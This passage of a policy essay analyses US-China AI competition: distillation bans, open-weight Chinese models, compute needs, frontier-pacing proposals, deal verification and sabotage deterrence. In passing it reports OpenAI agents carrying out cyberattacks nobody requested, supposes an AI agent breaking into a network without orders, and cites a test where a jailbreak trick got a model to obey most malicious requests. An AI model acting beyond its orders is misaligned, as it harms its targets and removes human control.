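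This ban resembles the Affiliates Rule, which the US government issued later that month and soon suspended as part of a truce with China. A company can impose such a ban without consulting allies or negotiating with Beijing, but it faces the same collective-action problem as a member of a supplier regime. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A Chinese-owned company in Singapore that lost access to Claude could still look for an American competitor willing to serve it.

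Enforcement depends on knowing the customer. A Chinese laboratory can buy access through a reseller or register under a false name, and a user may return through another account after the developer closes the first. The developer can still watch for suspicious patterns and cut off access at any time, but it loses both abilities once it hands over the weights.

Sharing information helps because a laboratory that one company has blocked may move to the next. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had begun exchanging information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The members of supplier regimes share their refusals for much the same reason. But companies have to be more careful than governments, since competitors that agree on which customers to refuse may violate antitrust law. In its paper *2028*, Anthropic asked Washington to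 make such sharing easier and to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal, which implies that existing law is unclear. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had by then unanimously approved a bill on the subject.

### China as the supplier

Chinese developers have published many of their best models, so American companies can use them without anyone's permission. Open-weight models spread quickly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found that in July 2025 five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old.

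In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models and called them good, fast and cheap. Beijing can't disable weights that an American company has already downloaded, whereas it can stop shipments of rare-earth magnets. A company that runs the models on its own servers also need not send data to China. It could still inherit hidden flaws or political bias from the developer, and it might come to depend on free updates that the developer could stop publishing. A hidden flaw would matter more in a power grid than in a travel app, so a government could reasonably keep the models out of sensitive infrastructure without banning them elsewhere.

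Such a restriction would not keep a published model from anyone else. Any user can remove the model's safeguards, which may be weak to begin with. Anthropic cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Forkast notes that DeepSeek's V4-Flash is outside the US government's review of frontier models, so a developer in Beijing can publish a model that no American official has examined.

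American companies disagree about what to do. On 24 July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive shared a letter from 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Palantir. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that the signatories urged Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" that could drive innovation overseas. The letter, published by Microsoft (2026), compares open-weight models to the open-source software on which large companies and the US military already rely. Several signatories would profit from wide use of open models, and Nvidia sells the chips to run them. But the 1990s offer some support for their concern about innovation moving abroad, because Brokat grew then by serving customers whom American browser makers were not allowed to serve.

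If American developers stopped publishing weights, Chinese models would probably take more of the market, much as Chinese drones did among buyers the United States had refused. That might not last. Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models private. They have the same commercial reasons to do so as American laboratories.

### Why weights are not like encryption

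Zimmermann wrote the first version of PGP largely alone, and any personal computer could run it. Training a frontier model takes a large team and tens of thousands of chips. An outsider that could not obtain American encryption software could write its own from published mathematics, as companies in 35 countries did. An outsider that wants to train a frontier model can use published AI research but still needs the chips.

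Even running a single copy takes expensive hardware. A one-terabyte model needs at least 13 H100s to fit in memory, which in practice means two standard servers with eight each. At $35,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the two servers cost about $560,000, which is too much for most individuals but easily affordable for a criminal gang or a small state.

Running many copies of a model takes far more hardware than encryption software did. A million people could run PGP on the computers they already owned. Suppose instead that a million AI agents each produce 50 tokens a second, using a model that applies 100 billion of its parameters to each token. Each token takes about 200 billion operations, so together the agents need 10^19 operations a second. If each H100 achieves a tenth of its peak speed, because agents spend much of their time rereading long documents, they need about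 100,000 H100s, which is more than the estimated capacity of Huawei's whole Horinger site.

Encryption also keeps its value much longer than model weights do. A good 128-bit cipher from the 1990s is still hard to break, so one leaked copy could defeat the controls for decades. A leaked AI model may trail the best ones within months, although it can still do any harm it could do the day it leaked. Controls on chips therefore limit how widely an outsider can use a copied model and how quickly it can build a better one. They restrain a small state or a criminal group much more than they restrain China, which by Epoch's estimates already had enough chips at the end of 2025 to run those million agents nearly twenty times over.

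## Proposals for restraint when a major AI power stays outside

China already has the chips to train and run powerful models, so anyone who wants to slow frontier AI development has to explain what China will do in the meantime.

### Spending a lead on safety

In the best-known plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive calls on companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors and a swarm of OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for (Amodei, 2026). Amodei wants each company to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on their rate of progress. Democratic governments would also seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models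 reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

China limits how much time the plan can gain. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) criticises the passage where Amodei says democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party.

If a leader that is L months ahead slows to a fraction v of its normal speed while the follower carries on as before, its lead lasts L / (1 − v) months. With a six-month lead, it could stop for six months, work at half speed for a year, or work at nine-tenths speed for five years. Each option gives the leader six more months than it would take to do the same work at normal speed. Recent tests put the American lead at four to eight months, well short of the year or two that Amodei wants.

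The lead may last longer than this, because a follower learns from the leader and has less to learn as it gets closer. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, derives the time a follower needs to catch a leader that has stopped:

T = L × (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

Here u is the follower's progress from the leader's ideas divided by its progress from its own research, at the moment the leader stops.

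| Share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader | 4-month lead | 6-month lead | 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| Half | 5.5 months | 8.3 months | 11.1 months |
| Four-fifths | 8.0 months | 12.1 months | 16.1 months |

Nobody has measured this share for China. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, judged that a follower about six months behind would need roughly twelve months to catch a halted leader. Gan inferred from this that the share is about four-fifths. If Chinese laboratories rely less on American ideas than that, they would catch up with halted American companies sooner.

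Amodei would also lengthen the lead by restricting China's access to compute. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. In the formula, halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's ideas would lengthen a twelve-month lead to about sixteen months. Halving the speed of the follower's own research would have about the same effect, but it would require removing three-quarters of the follower's research compute if, as Gan assumes, research speed rises only with the square root of compute.

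Pacing and denial are compatible in principle, because the 12- to 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes to secure would be long enough for the slowdown Amodei describes. But the United States can use that lead only once. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions the company's assumption that the next two years or so will decide the contest. If critical capabilities arrive later, companies that slow down now will have used up their lead on less dangerous models.

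Slowing down can also backfire. Gan simulated two rules that make the leading country's own AI safer: a monthly ceiling on risk and a required lag in the models that laboratories use for research. Both rules raised the risk to the world when the follower kept racing, because they slowed the leader late in development, when models were highly capable and the follower could catch up.

Anthropic has since tried restraint on its own. In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. Anthropic's competitors kept working, and Anthropic continued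 smaller-scale research. A pause by every leading American company would presumably achieve far more, but Chinese companies would still keep working.

Beijing responded mainly to the call for restrictions on China. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, though this commercial interest doesn't make the plan wrong. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, identified a real difficulty when he told the state newspaper Global Times that Amodei accepts the eventual need for Chinese cooperation while proposing restrictions to slow China down. A supporter could answer that China will have more reason to negotiate once it is clearly behind.

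China might also have more reason to act aggressively. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing could move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed US companies were close to a decisive advance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. China may feel compelled to try if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

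### Threats that China can escape by agreeing

If China slowed down too, the size of the American lead would no longer limit the length of the pause. In Gan's scenario, full-speed development by the leader carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and the global chance is 80 percent if both countries race. A twelve-month pause by both cuts the global chance to 27 percent. The same pause by the leader alone cuts it to 29 percent, but the leader could not extend that pause without letting the follower overtake it. A 24-month pause by both cuts the chance to 7 percent.

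These percentages are illustrative, and they assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other. If the follower instead also finishes development under the same risks, the 24-month pause leaves the chance of catastrophe at 79 percent.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It proposes that the United States be ready to throttle China's progress and use that threat to obtain a deal that restrains both sides. The obvious targets are the chips, tools and rented compute that Washington already restricts.

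Such a threat works only if China can escape it by agreeing to restraint. A government that expects to be short of chips whatever it does has no reason to agree. Washington would therefore have to relax its export controls if China complied and restore them if China cheated. Amodei's November essay instead calls for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". If the United States means to keep the controls permanently, it cannot offer to relax them in return for restraint.

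Controls are harder to restore for some goods than for others. Chips already in China would keep working even if China broke the deal. Rented compute is easier to withdraw, and chipmaking tools fall in between because they need regular servicing. A deal that supplied China through foreign data centres, or in yearly instalments, would preserve more leverage than one that shipped it a million chips at once.

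Even then, the extra compute could make the deal harder to police. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind the leader but with equal compute catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Inspectors then have less time to discover cheating, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This makes chips, the most obvious thing Washington has to offer, awkward to trade for restraint.

A simple calculation shows how much detection a deal might need. Gan assigns each country a value of 2.5 for cooperating, 1.0 for an open race and 3.2 for a secret advance that nobody catches in time. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average. That falls to 2.5, the value of cooperating, when p is about 32 percent. This detection rate is low, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

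Cheating also becomes harder to deter as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding compute, so a follower that broke the deal after 24 months could catch up in 5.7 months. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that point to about 32 months. Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal for a US-Chinese pause, would have to last five years, from 2035 to 2040.

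American offers have changed Chinese behaviour before, as with reactor technology in the 1990s. But for much of 2026 Beijing kept out H200s that Washington was willing to sell, which suggests it would not concede much for chips of that class. It would probably concede more for EUV machines or Nvidia's newest chips, which Washington is least willing to sell. Such offers will also lose value as China's own chips and tools improve.

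Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, opposes using safety as a bargaining chip. She wants the two governments to keep safety talks separate from their economic contest, so that each can learn what risks the other fears and how it is addressing them. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has warned that such talks could become another attempt to contain Chinese technology. An open threat to hold back China's AI development would seem to confirm that warning. However, separate talks are better suited to exchanging information than to arranging a pause, because a government that gives up progress will want something in return.

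### Making it costly to stay out

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gave outsiders a practical reason to join. Members stopped importing the main chemicals from nonmembers in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. The economist Scott Barrett, whom Gan cites, argues that environmental treaties work when their terms make it worthwhile for each country to join and comply.

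Suppose a country earns 100 a year from exporting refrigerators and similar goods, and joining the treaty would cost it 30. It gains by joining once members buy more than 30 percent of those exports. Each new member raises that share for the countries still outside, so a treaty that starts with the largest markets can draw in the rest.

Cheap substitutes lowered the cost of joining the Montreal Protocol. Chemical companies such as DuPont could sell replacements for the chemicals they gave up, and some electronics factories found they could clean circuit boards with water. In 1990 the members also created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also had ten more years to comply. By September 2009 every member of the United Nations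 had joined.

Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023) propose a similar scheme in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An international organisation would certify that countries, not individual companies, met agreed standards for overseeing AI. Members would ban imports of goods from uncertified countries if AI was used to make them, and could refuse to export specialised chips to those countries. The organisation could make both bans a condition of certification, which would discourage members from undercutting each other. Like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the plan offers technology in return for restraint, so China could get chips by meeting the standards.

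The plan would probably work better on small states than on China. One of its models is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and lists countries that fall short. Small states often change their laws to get off its lists. But in 2023 the task force suspended Russia's membership without blacklisting it.

China produces nearly 30 percent of the world's manufactured goods, and AI may soon play some part in making most of them. A broad import ban would hurt China's customers, and China could retaliate by withholding rare earths. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which goods the ban covered. Members of the ozone treaty considered banning goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible.

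There is also no cheap substitute for frontier AI. To join, China would have to slow down a technology it expects to matter to its whole economy and its armed forces, or open it to inspection. The ozone fund spent roughly $4 billion in its first three decades, about a twentieth of what Microsoft invested in 2025, so aid on that scale would do little to persuade China to join. The closest thing to a substitute would be a method that made powerful models safe with little loss of performance, and Chinese developers might adopt that without any trade ban.

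Cheating on the ozone treaty was also easier to detect than cheating on AI limits would be. In 2019 researchers used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of an unexpected rise in one banned chemical to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Satellites can find a data centre like the one at Horinger but cannot show what its chips are computing.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of restraint that does not require China to join a treaty. It argues that no great power will let a rival get far ahead in AI, because the rival might dominate it or lose control of the technology. A country that seeks dominance should therefore expect others to sabotage its project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

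Sabotage could begin with spies or hackers who quietly spoil a training run. It could escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally to missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps clear in advance and build large data centres away from cities. They also recommend inspections, so that nobody attacks a site that only serves customers. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it.

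Their strategy still includes controls on chips and weights, but mainly to keep them from terrorists and small pariah states. They think all nations have an interest in this, so China could help enforce the controls rather than be their main target, much as Moscow helped in the early Nuclear Suppliers Group. This is probably the most achievable part of the strategy, although Chinese developers would eventually have to stop publishing the weights of their most dangerous models.

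The nuclear comparison has limits. A training run for a dangerous model looks much like any other, so it is harder to recognise than a missile launch. Progress may also come in many small steps, with no obvious moment to strike. A government could therefore wait too long or destroy a data centre that posed no threat.

Secret sabotage may also fail to deter. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend developing cyberattacks that leave few signs, and note that the unpredictability of training helps hide sabotage. But a developer that blames a failed run on a software bug has no reason to feel deterred. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that each side must know the other is ready to attack, so governments would have to publicize their ability to attack while hiding the attacks themselves.

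The delay could be short as well. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, which Iran replaced within about a year. AI developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a cyberattack might set them back only days or weeks. Destroying the chips would delay them far longer, but it would be an act of war against a nuclear power. It might also push the work into secrecy, as happened in Iraq after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981.

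This strategy conflicts with Amodei's plan. If a great power will not accept a large disadvantage in AI, China would try to sabotage a 12- to 24-month American lead. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that the risk of sabotage exists whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy, and they are probably right. That risk is a good reason for inspections and emergency communications, which would be useful even to governments that never intend to attack a data centre.

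### Preparing for models that nobody can withhold

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put less weight on who has the best model. In *The Missing Quadrant in Responses to AI* (2026), they expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

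Resilience means making a society harder to damage, whoever holds the model. A hospital that has fixed the flaws in its software is safer from attack, whether the attacker uses an American, Chinese or stolen model. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse requests for known pathogens, whichever model was used to write them. A country can start on such measures without persuading China to join, and they still help after a developer has published a model's weights, when export controls no longer can.

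Delay can give defenders time to prepare. Chinese models are about four months behind American ones at cyberattack, so defenders who use the best American models have roughly that long to find and repair flaws first. Some flaws take years to repair, as happened with export-grade encryption keys that remained in use.

Resilience offers less protection against a rival's armed forces, or against an AI system that its developers can no longer control. It also depends on institutions adapting in time. Leicht and Singer (2026) warn in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI. If AI research accelerates as Amodei fears, the organisations that most need to prepare may be among the slowest to do so.

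### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi have agreed to much less than any of these proposals would require. Thorbecke notes that official engagement on AI safety had stopped for two years before the governments said they would resume it. At their Washington summit in September 2026, the two leaders set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

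If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network without orders, Washington could use the incident channel to explain what had happened before Beijing took it for an attack. Amodei welcomed the channel in November. But the fact sheet doesn't commit either country to slowing development, declaring its chips or admitting inspectors.

Export controls remained in dispute. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that the two sides extended their trade truce only two months beyond November and left technology restrictions and rare-earth supplies to later talks. They had set November as the deadline for the next AI exchange, which The Korea Times linked to the Asia-Pacific summit that China was due to host in Shenzhen. That same month, the United States extended its chip controls to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies.
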